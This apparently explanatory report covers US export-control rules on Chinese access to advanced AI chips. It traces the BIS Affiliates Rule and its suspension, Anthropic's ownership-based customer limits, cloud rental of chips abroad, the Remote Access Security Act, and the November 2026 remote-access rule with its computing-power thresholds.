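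According to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy*, McGuire also warned that the same subsidiaries could order advanced chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, because BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing the extra checks that foundries must carry out on such orders.

### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List covered a listed company and any branch that was not "legally distinct" from it. It did not cover a subsidiary that was a separate legal entity unless BIS listed it too. Nearly every entry also applied in only one country, so a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia could order goods that its head office could not, as long as nothing suggested the goods would go on to China. BIS complained that listed companies could set up new companies, and that it had to keep publishing rules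 to add them to the list.

BIS replaced this standard on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which took effect immediately. Any foreign company came under Entity List restrictions if one or more listed companies owned at least 50 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. The same threshold applied to owners on the Military End-User List and to certain owners under Treasury sanctions. Where the owners faced different restrictions, the strictest applied. BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which had long used it for financial sanctions. A temporary licence allowed some deals to continue for 60 days, including deals with joint ventures that had American or allied partners. The rule did not cover companies in the United States, even those owned by a listed company.

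Under the rule, BIS could penalise a seller for a shipment even if he did not know that a listed company owned half of his customer, although it would take his ignorance into account in setting the penalty. If he knew of a listed owner but did not know how large its stake was, he had to find out, use a licence exception or apply for a licence.

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended its October restrictions on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and in return the United States suspended the rule (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). The suspension ran from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026. It applied to owners from every country (Thompson Hine, *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule*, 2025),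 although the White House had presented it as part of a bargain with China.

On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their truce to 10 January 2027. He did not say whether this included the Affiliates Rule, and National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) complains that companies had to guess. On 5 November, four days before the rule's suspension was due to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which also runs to 10 January. China matched it by suspending its own export restrictions on 16 American entities for another two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities for two months* (2026) describes this as carrying out the results of the trade talks.

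BIS has not withdrawn or changed the rule, and it has not yet considered the public's comments. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the rule will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again. Meanwhile, the old standard applies. If BIS had listed the Beijing company in the example, the Singapore firm could today order most American goods in its own name, but not advanced chips, which fall under the parent test.

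### Anthropic's limit on its customers

Companies can also refuse customers because of their ownership without any law requiring it. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, already refused service in several countries, including China. In September 2025 it extended the refusal to organisations controlled by companies from those countries, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an excluded country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use its models to build competing ones, for example by training a new model on Claude's answers.

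This limit combines the test based on the parent's nationality with an ownership threshold close to that of the Affiliates Rule. The Singapore firm in the example could not become a customer, even if no government had listed its parent. The Malaysian firm falls below the threshold, but Anthropic could still turn it away if the Singapore firm controlled it in practice.

A developer's own limit on who may own its customers can go further than the law, because a company may choose its customers for reasons that would never justify a licence requirement. The penalty is also milder, because a customer that lies about its owners breaks a contract and loses its account but can switch to another developer or download a model whose weights are public.

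### Objections and replies

Critics can say that the headquarters and parent tests amount to guilt by nationality. A Chinese retailer's Singapore warehouse business needs the same licence as an arms maker's subsidiary, and nobody has to show that it did anything wrong. The best reply is that a parent company can order a wholly owned subsidiary to run whatever the parent wants on its chips, so a sale to the Singapore firm is in substance a sale to its Chinese parent. This argument weakens as the parent's stake shrinks, and at 40 per cent it depends on who holds the rest.

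The tests are also less sweeping than the charge suggests. They apply to companies, so neither test covers a Chinese citizen merely because she founds a firm in Singapore with her own savings. They lead to a licence application, not an automatic refusal, though for the best chips refusal is seldom in doubt. In its November 2026 rule, BIS exempted computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products to shoppers, because it did not consider them a comparable threat.

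The Affiliates Rule does not depend on nationality, but it creates guilt by association. BIS may list a company only on "specific and articulable facts", while the company's subsidiaries would inherit its restrictions without any finding about them. A subsidiary can ask for an exclusion from a committee with members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments and sometimes the Treasury. The committee adds companies to the Entity List by majority vote but changes an entry only by unanimous vote, so excluding a harmless subsidiary requires more votes than listing its parent did.

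A fixed threshold also lets owners free a subsidiary by selling just enough of it. A listed company that cuts its stake from 60 to 49 per cent frees its subsidiary from the Affiliates Rule, and a complete spin-off works under either standard. Huawei, which BIS listed in 2019, sold its Honor phone business to a group of Chinese buyers in November 2020, and Honor could then buy American chips again. Defenders can reply that the rule should work this way, since an owner who really sells also gives up control. But it is hard to tell a real sale from a sale to friends. BIS treats a significant minority stake, or overlapping board members, as a red flag, and it can still list any company by name, although the Affiliates Rule was meant to end the need to name companies one by one.

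The rule also covers only companies owned by listed ones, not a listed company's parent or sister companies, although BIS advises caution with parents. A lower threshold would not bring in either group, and it would do little against owners who hide their stakes behind nominees or the shell companies that smugglers use. BIS nevertheless invited comments on whether 50 per cent was too high.

These distinctions burden small sellers most. To apply the parent test, a seller needs to know only where the customer's top parent company is located. Under the Affiliates Rule, the seller must find the names and percentages of all owners at every level and check them against several lists, and BIS conceded that its public screening list would no longer be complete. BIS replied that exporters should already be doing this work for Treasury sanctions and that commercial screening services sell the data.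 But the Treasury's list and the Entity List contain different names, so sellers have to search both.

BIS expected the rule to produce 245 extra licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each, or about 120 hours for the entire economy. That estimate covers only the time spent on the forms. It omits the time sellers must spend searching company registers to find out whether they need a form at all, including for the great majority of customers, who turn out to have no listed owner.

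## Why could companies rent the chips they were barred from buying?

Nobody may sell a server full of advanced AI chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company without an American licence, but until 19 November 2026 the subsidiary could rent one. A Malaysian company with no Chinese owners could buy the chips, install them in its own data centre and rent them to the subsidiary over the internet. The subsidiary could train a model on them and download it. In July 2026, the law firm Freshfields found in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* that American controls did not generally stop data centres from renting out chips this way, even to customers in China.

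The headquarters and parent tests apply to whoever receives the chips, and a renter never receives them. BIS had taken this view of rented computers since 2009, long before AI companies needed thousands of chips to train a model.

### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 a company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to firms that let customers run programs on remote computers. BIS replied with an advisory opinion on 13 January 2009. The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, and BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity sends the customer none of these, so the service itself was outside the EAR. The provider would export something only if it also sent the customer controlled software, or unpublished manuals and instructions for using the system.

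The company also asked who exports the results when a foreign customer downloads them. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States who controls the shipment and is one of the parties that mainly benefit from it. BIS held that the customer gets the benefit, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. A customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, because it is not in the United States. So in the ordinary case, no one counted as the exporter.

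BIS added that providers did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. US persons, including cloud providers, still needed a licence before knowingly assisting certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work. But the company had told BIS that providers could not see what their customers were running, and a provider in that position would seldom know enough to need a licence.

The opinion also dealt with an older restriction on remote use. Under one licence exception, companies could export computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, "either physically or computationally". BIS dropped this condition as impractical for a cloud that spread work over many machines, when nobody could tell which machine a customer was using. But it did not deny that it could attach conditions on remote use to an exported computer.

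The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the second opinion, listed as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", on 11 January 2011. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, and it can require the same licence as sending the technology to that person's home country. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), BIS held that a cloud provider did not need such licences for foreign technicians who could see customers' controlled data, because the provider was not the exporter of that data. The lawyer Clif Burns (2011) pointed out that the problem was not limited to cloud computing, because foreign administrators also run many of the servers that carry ordinary internet traffic.

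The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), applied the same reasoning to software. A foreign customer who runs a program on an American server, without downloading it, sends data in and gets processed data back. The bureau found that this did not export software, although it might export technology. It therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when a foreign government used restricted encryption software this way. Latham & Watkins credit the opinion with letting online software companies grow without treating every customer as a possible export.

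BIS wrote all three advisory opinions in response to particular companies' questions about their own circumstances, and never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. They were still its main guidance on the subject when it stopped unlicensed sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022.

### Data centres abroad and in the United States

Chinese companies could rent chips in data centres in third countries or in the United States, and BIS had different powers over each. Tan (2026) explains the difference in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

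Chips in a Malaysian data centre have crossed a border, so BIS could have required a licence for them, on the condition that the data centre not rent them to Chinese companies. It chose not to use this power for third countries, under both President Biden and President Trump, until the November 2026 rule. Tan thinks officials probably did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

Chips in a Texas data centre have not been exported, so an American chipmaker may sell them to any company operating in the United States, including a foreign company's subsidiary, without a BIS licence that could carry conditions. BIS could regulate the rental of those chips only by treating it as an export, which it had declined to do in 2009. If the bureau's reading of its own powers is right, closing this gap was up to Congress.

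Most of the documented cases involve data centres in third countries. Tan suggests that Chinese companies prefer these because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil, and warns that a ban covering only foreign data centres would encourage them to move to American ones.

### What Chinese companies rented

The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that the voice recognition company iFlytek was renting Nvidia's A100 chips, according to two employees (quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese AI Groups Use Cloud Services To Evade US Chip Export Controls*). BIS had put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, but renting it a restricted chip was a service and needed no licence.

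In 2024 Reuters searched Chinese procurement records and found that Shenzhen University, a state institution, had used A100 and H100 chips through Amazon Web Services, the largest American cloud provider. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow of the Center for a New American Security, stresses that the case came to light only because journalists read the records. Amazon has data centres in many countries, so the provider's name alone does not show where the chips were.

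Later deals were larger and more clearly based in third countries. According to Tan and a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. The following month, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Many Chinese customers there have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

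The Trump administration accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese model developer, of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Renting the chips was not in itself illegal at the time.

### Estimates of the total

No public register records these rentals. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that none of the four major American cloud providers would say how much of their capacity served companies headquartered in China.

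The most quoted estimate comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* says that renting could increase the computing power available to China by at least 60 per cent in 2026. The paper cites King (2026), *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, for this figure. King calculated an upper and a lower limit in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100.

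For the upper limit, King started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out computers, which left 16 million. The leading American AI developers were using about 5 million of those, and further deductions left about 9 million that anyone could rent. That is the whole rental market, which Chinese companies share with the rest of the world.

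The lower limit, 670,000, is based on rentals that journalists had reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near it if the reports are accurate. IAPS gives its percentage as "at least" because it uses this lower limit. But the reports may overstate some deals, for example by counting data centres still under construction, so the true figure could be lower.

ChinaTalk ran a simulation that gave each known or suspected cluster a range of possible sizes, drew values from those ranges many times and applied a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. The median total was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance.

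The two estimates overlap, but the percentage depends on how much computing power China already has. Renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would be a 60 per cent increase only if China had about 1.1 million of its own. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million, including smuggled and Chinese-made chips, which would make the increase 37 per cent. A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's computing power from the needs of its AI models and reached almost the same total, 2.8 million, owned and rented together. The agreement supports the total more than the rented part, and the article's author conceded that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

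Distance doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using the rented chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubted they could because of the delay in sending signals so far. During training, chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, and the customer can wait a few hundred milliseconds for a progress update. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also suggest that such training is possible.

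### Identifying customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal carried out orders that President Trump signed in January 2021 and President Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on emergency powers against cyberattacks, so it would have applied whether or not a rental counted as an export. It still would not have covered an independent Malaysian data centre.

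Commerce never finished the rule. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own earlier order in place, and in spring 2026 cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The article responds to the objection that such a duty would be surveillance by comparing it with banking. Banks check who their customers are and report suspicious transactions without letting the government see everyone's accounts. A cloud provider could likewise report a customer's name without revealing what the customer computes.

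In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Reporting would be voluntary, so the bill might help providers that already have suspicions but would give those that prefer not to look no reason to start.

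### The statement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. BIS warned that a supplier could need a licence if it knew that a data centre would use its chips to train a model for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the model was meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A data centre that already had the chips could also need a licence to train such a model, since this would change the chips' end use. The warning also covered US persons who supported such training.

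The statement extended the 2009 reasoning from missiles to AI. A rental was still not an export, but a supplier who knew of a forbidden purpose could not use that as a defense. The statement did not restrict ordinary commercial training, and customers working for military intelligence rarely tell their cloud provider.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities that the government can license under the Export Control Reform Act. The House passed a first version in September 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025. The House passed H.R. 2683 on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

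The House bill covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", in the words that Latham & Watkins quote. The two bills differ in scope:

| | House bill, H.R. 2683 | Senate bill, S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Access to what | Any item subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
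| By what means | Any network connection, including cloud services | Cloud infrastructure services, such as rented servers, processors and storage |
| When Commerce may act | If it finds that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy | If it finds that the access endangers national security |

The House bill would reach American data centres as well as foreign ones that use American chips, because the EAR cover everything located in the United States. The Senate bill's examples of dangerous uses include surveillance that undermines human rights, offensive cyber operations, and the training of models that could enable weapons of mass destruction or evade human oversight, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

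IAPS considers the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow because it covers only infrastructure as a service, in which the customer rents bare machines. A Chinese developer could instead rent a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software along with the machines, and train the same model without falling under the law. IAPS wants the definition to include such platforms. The House text goes further and appears to cover finished software that runs online, which could include access to AI models.

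The Senate definition may have another gap. As IAPS summarises it, the definition covers companies located or headquartered in the listed countries and anyone subject to those countries' jurisdiction, but it doesn't consider where a company's parent is based. A listed-country company's subsidiary in Singapore, if run from there, could argue that the definition doesn't cover it.

Neither bill would forbid rentals on its own. BIS would have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. In November 2026 it issued a rule without waiting for Congress, but that rule applies to the chips that data centres receive and use. Either bill would let BIS require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips are.

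As of early December 2026 the bill had not become law, but a related text was close to doing so. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the annual defence bill, including provisions on remote access that McCormick supports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The leaders had not yet published the final package, so it was unclear which definition of remote access they had chosen.

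Nvidia had meanwhile warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act could expose them and Nvidia to prosecution, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. It also told them it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. Under that limit, a data centre with 100,000 chips could still rent 50,000 to Chinese firms, more than three times what Tencent reserved in Japan.

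### Dependence and visibility

Tan makes a strategic case for leaving the gap open. Renting keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and earns money for American chipmakers and cloud providers. It may also let American intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. Washington could still cut off access in a crisis, but it can use that threat only once.

For Washington, renting out a chip has an advantage over selling it, because the data centre can switch it off. But a developer that has trained a model in Johor and downloaded the weights keeps the model after the contract ends. The threat of losing access therefore constrains a company at the frontier, which needs further training runs, but hardly constrains one that only wanted a single model for surveillance.

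Chinese policy also suggests that renting has weakened American leverage. Beijing could hold back H200 chips while Chinese AI companies used better American chips abroad. Tan sees remote access as one more reason Beijing feels less need for American chips at home. Supporters of controls add that rented chips help Chinese developers catch up with American developers and then compete with them for customers.

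The argument about visibility is weaker in practice than in principle. American surveillance law allows the government to collect information about foreigners from American cloud providers. The providers could technically monitor what their customers run, but they generally say they do not, and King knew of none that reports its Chinese rentals to the government. If Chinese companies choose third countries to avoid American surveillance, as Tan suspects, the agencies have the least visibility in the places where those companies rent most. Intelligence agencies may know more than they disclose, so an outsider cannot settle the point. Requiring providers to identify their customers would give Washington some of this visibility without its having to permit every rental.

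The stronger objections are that a ban could provoke other countries and would be hard to enforce. China could retaliate, as it did with rare earths after the Affiliates Rule, and it makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets. Governments in Southeast Asia may resent American rules about who can use data centres on their soil, and those data centres could switch to Chinese chips to escape the paperwork. A switch is unlikely for now, because China has too few chips to export many. BIS already struggles to police shipments of physical chips, so cloud providers would have to do most of the checking, and customers can use shell companies and disguise their location.

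Critics of a ban also doubt that individual renters matter much. INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to adapt an existing frontier model, but Tan puts them orders of magnitude below what training a new one would take. It is harder to say that of ByteDance's cluster in Johor. Tan would therefore have BIS review licences only for clusters large enough to train frontier models, and impose strict customer checks on companies linked to the Entity List. Under those rules INF Tech could have kept its chips in Indonesia, but a larger company could also have kept its chips by splitting its training among several providers, each of which saw only part of it.

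## What must data centres and chip sellers now find out about their customers?

Chinese companies lost much of this freedom to rent on 19 November 2026, when the Federal Register published the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule on remote access. It is an interim final rule, which binds companies at once, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. WilmerHale read the credit as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

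The main addition to the EAR is section 744.24, which formally still regulates chips rather than rentals. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives "covered companies" more than a set amount of computing power. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Whoever sells or holds the chips must therefore find out who is using them.

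### Which chips and which data centres

Section 744.24 applies to the advanced AI chips under 3A090, the computers built around them under 4A090, other products that contain them, and the related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor, although that memory also falls under 3A090.

The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, including those in Frankfurt and Tokyo as well as Johor. WilmerHale notes that section 744.24, unlike the same rule's licence requirement for five destination countries, has no exemption for American companies that run data centres abroad.

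The EAR's "de minimis" provisions ordinarily exempt a foreign-made product, such as a server, if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value. Holland & Knight explain that companies may not use these provisions for American chips if they have reason to know that someone will use the finished machine in a way section 744.24 restricts.

No licence exception applies, but BIS reviews applications case by case, which is oddly lenient compared with the rules on buying. Under the January 2026 policy, a Beijing company that wants H200s for its own data centre in Japan faces a presumption of denial, but a Japanese operator that wants to buy the same chips and rent them to that company gets a case-by-case review.

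### Twelve million TPP in chips

The threshold is "more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP". A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the total for all the chips in a group.

Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A covered company that rents 757 of them has access to 11,984,824 TPP, just under the limit. With one more it has 12,000,656. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) made the same calculation for newer hardware:

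| Hardware | TPP per unit | Fewest units above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

Every large rental that journalists have reported is far above this threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan total 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia would total about seven times the threshold if they were B200s. BIS therefore chose a much stricter limit than Tan's proposal to review only clusters big enough to train a frontier model.

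The new threshold is also stricter than earlier American ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS guidance from May 2025 told exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 95 servers needed to exceed the new threshold would use only about one megawatt before cooling.

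TPP measures speed, and the definition adds up the chips a customer rents without counting the hours. Under that wording, a Chinese firm that rents 758 H100s for a weekend exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though the second firm does far more computing. A limit in chip-hours would have matched the danger better, since a slower cluster can train the same model if it has longer. It would also have been harder to apply, because a seller cannot know at the time of sale how long each customer will stay.

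BIS anticipated that operators might divide a customer's chips between buildings, so the threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers". These are separate sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator that pools 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Johor for one covered customer has to count 800.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds that the rule does not settle whether an operator must add up the access of separate restricted companies. Three unrelated Chinese firms using 300 H100s each would all be well below the threshold, but their combined access would be 14.2 million TPP. The purpose of the rule favours adding them, because BIS is regulating the operator, which would be supplying 900 chips. A cautious operator will add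 them. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider keeping the computing power for covered customers separate from the rest.

### When the chips are already installed

A data centre may buy chips to serve a European bank and later rent them to a Chinese developer. BIS treats this as an in-country transfer, because the EAR define a change of end use that way, so the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. The requirement applies to whoever holds the equipment, even a company that had no part in importing it.

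The original seller does not control how the buyer later uses the chips. But when it ships them without a licence, it must notify the recipient that using them to give covered companies more than 12 million TPP will require BIS authorisation, and that whoever uses them this way must obtain it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). An operator that has received this notice cannot easily claim later that it had not heard of the rule.

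A data centre that was already providing a "significant volume" of computing power to covered companies before the rule was published has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Applying by then is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that the rule does not define "significant volume", although WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold.

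The legal basis for the deadline is also uncertain. Section 744.24 requires a licence for an export, a reexport or a transfer, and an operator that keeps serving the same Chinese customer with the same chips does none of these. WilmerHale could not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. The penalty BIS names for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions", which suggests it expects to enforce the deadline by cutting off an operator's supply of new chips. For a data centre that plans to replace its hardware every few years, that could be worse than a fine.

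### Customers of customers

A renter's name and address may not show that it is acting for a covered company. BIS therefore also counts computing power that a data centre provides "for" a covered company through someone else. The preamble, which explains the rule before the legal text, gives the example of a customer from outside the D:5 countries that trains or helps train AI models for a D:5 company, or provides models to one.

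Training for hire is the obvious way to evade the rule, and covering it follows from the rule's purpose. Providing models is a much broader category. A Japanese developer might rent 5,000 chips, train a general-purpose model for its home market and sell access to thousands of customers, a few of them Chinese firms. Read literally, the preamble could bring the developer's data centre under the control, and the passage does not specify how many of the 5,000 chips would count towards the threshold.

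To use the exception for commercial recommender systems, an exporter must find out what the customer is running. BIS defines these systems as AI tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content to users. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that a system containing a generative model, which produces new text or images, does not qualify. The exporter must also report the arrangement to BIS online.

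Because of the word "exclusively", a video company could not use the exception for a cluster on which it both ranks clips and trains a language model. Since the same chips can do both jobs, an operator that relies on the exception will have to start monitoring the work or trust the customer's word. The companies BIS has exempted include some of China's strongest AI developers.

### The two layers of checking

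Chip sellers already had to know their customers, and under the November rule they also have to know how those customers check their own customers. Under a note to section 744.24, a seller that wants to show it lacked knowledge of a restricted use "will be expected to obtain and be able to provide sufficient information" about the foreign data centre's know-your-customer checks. Those checks must cover whether persons in D:5 countries or Macau directly or indirectly own or control any of the data centre's customers. BIS had already made customer screening a condition of licensed H200 sales to China, in text published in January (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule extends a similar demand to sales that may need no licence.

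For example, an operator in Osaka might order 2,000 H100s from an American server maker. It plans to rent 800 to a Japanese carmaker, 300 to the Malaysian firm from the earlier example, in which a Beijing company ultimately owns 40 per cent, and 900 to a Japanese AI laboratory. None of the three is Chinese. When the server maker asks for the operator's customer checks, the operator asks what the laboratory's chips are for and learns that the laboratory will train a model for a Chinese retailer. The laboratory's 900 chips come to 14.2 million TPP. The server maker now knows that they will provide more than the permitted amount of computing power for a covered company, so it needs a licence to ship them.

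The operator has to find out about the Beijing company's 40 per cent stake in the Malaysian firm, but the licence requirement depends on the firm's headquarters and ultimate parent. BIS wanted the wider inquiry so that companies could not escape through "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Holland & Knight think the note may stretch the idea of an ultimate parent to include control as well as ownership. Jones Day go further and describe the licence requirement as covering companies that persons in D:5 countries own or control. On a strict reading, the stake does not trigger the requirement by itself, though the operator would record it and ask further questions. On Jones Day's reading, the stake could decide whether the firm counts towards the threshold, if it gives the Beijing company control.

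The Osaka operator might also refuse to answer, perhaps because its contracts promise customers confidentiality. Under the rule, the refusal is a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'", so a seller that ships the chips without resolving it cannot later plead ignorance. The seller can instead look for the answer elsewhere, apply for a licence or give up the sale.

This reverses BIS's 2009 position, under which a provider that could not see its customers' work would seldom know enough to need a licence. Not knowing protected everyone in the supply chain, so nobody had a reason to ask. Under the presumption, the seller has a reason to insist on an answer, and a data centre that doesn't give one risks losing its supply of chips.

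The presumption applies even when an operator honestly cannot answer. An operator may rent capacity to a reseller under a contract that does not entitle it to the names of the reseller's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to have to amend such contracts, and their customers may have to change their own terms of service in turn. A large cloud company can impose new terms on its customers, but this may be much harder for a small data centre with one big tenant.

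### A second test, based on shares

The preamble to the same rule interprets an older provision, section 744.23(a)(3), which since 2023 has required a licence to send advanced chips to any destination "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Most companies took this to mean that a Chinese firm could not buy or receive the chips. BIS says "for" also applies when such a firm is the direct or indirect purchaser, or is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the centre's total computing power.

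The new section measures the amount that covered companies rent, while BIS's reading of the old one measures one company's share. The two can give opposite answers, as these cases with a single Chinese customer show:

| H100s the Chinese firm rents | H100s in the data centre | TPP rented | Share | Section 744.24 | BIS's reading of section 744.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 600 | 9,499,200 | 100% | Below the threshold | Licence needed |
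| 800 | 10,000 | 12,665,600 | 8% | Licence needed | Not covered |
| 6,000 | 10,000 | 94,992,000 | 60% | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 750 | 1,500 | 11,874,000 | 50% | Below the threshold | Not covered |

If the firm uses 600 chips, it is at 79 per cent of the new threshold, and section 744.24 alone would let the operator buy the chips for it freely. But the firm is the data centre's only user, so on BIS's reading the operator was acquiring the chips for it. If the firm instead uses 800 of a data centre's 10,000 chips, nobody could plausibly claim that the operator built the data centre for it, yet the firm has access to more than 12 million TPP.

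The share test has no minimum size in the passage Holland & Knight quote, so a single eight-chip server in its own small data centre, rented to one Chinese start-up, would seem to meet it. The result also depends on what counts as the data centre. If an operator sets aside a hall of 600 chips for one tenant on a campus of 10,000, the tenant uses all of the hall but only 6 per cent of the campus.

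Nvidia's own limit of one half resembles the share test, but meeting it doesn't ensure that an operator stays below the new threshold. An operator with 100,000 H100s could stay within Nvidia's limit and still supply 66 times the amount that requires a licence.

### Was renting illegal since 2023?

BIS says in the preamble that the section 744.23 control "is not, and has never been limited" to sales in which the Chinese firm is the recipient or end user, and that companies that broke it should report themselves. If BIS is right, some operators and chip sellers have unknowingly been violating American law for up to three years.

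The reading has some merit. The drafters wrote "for an entity" rather than "to an entity", and the wider word must cover some additional cases. If a Chinese company commissions a data centre in Johor, chooses the chips and books the whole building for seven years, the operator has bought those chips for it in any ordinary sense of "for". Without some such rule, a company could avoid the parent test by having another firm sign the purchase order.

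The case against BIS's claim that its rules already forbade majority use by any Chinese company rests mostly on its own earlier guidance. BIS had treated rentals as a service since 2009, and its May 2025 statement warned only about training for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which would be strange if all such majority use was already forbidden. Lawyers, including Freshfields in July 2026, naturally concluded that other rentals were allowed. After the rule came out, A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) still described restricted companies as having "been able to" rent capacity abroad, and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney wrote that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it. The National Law Review article also criticises BIS for presenting a new restriction as an old one.

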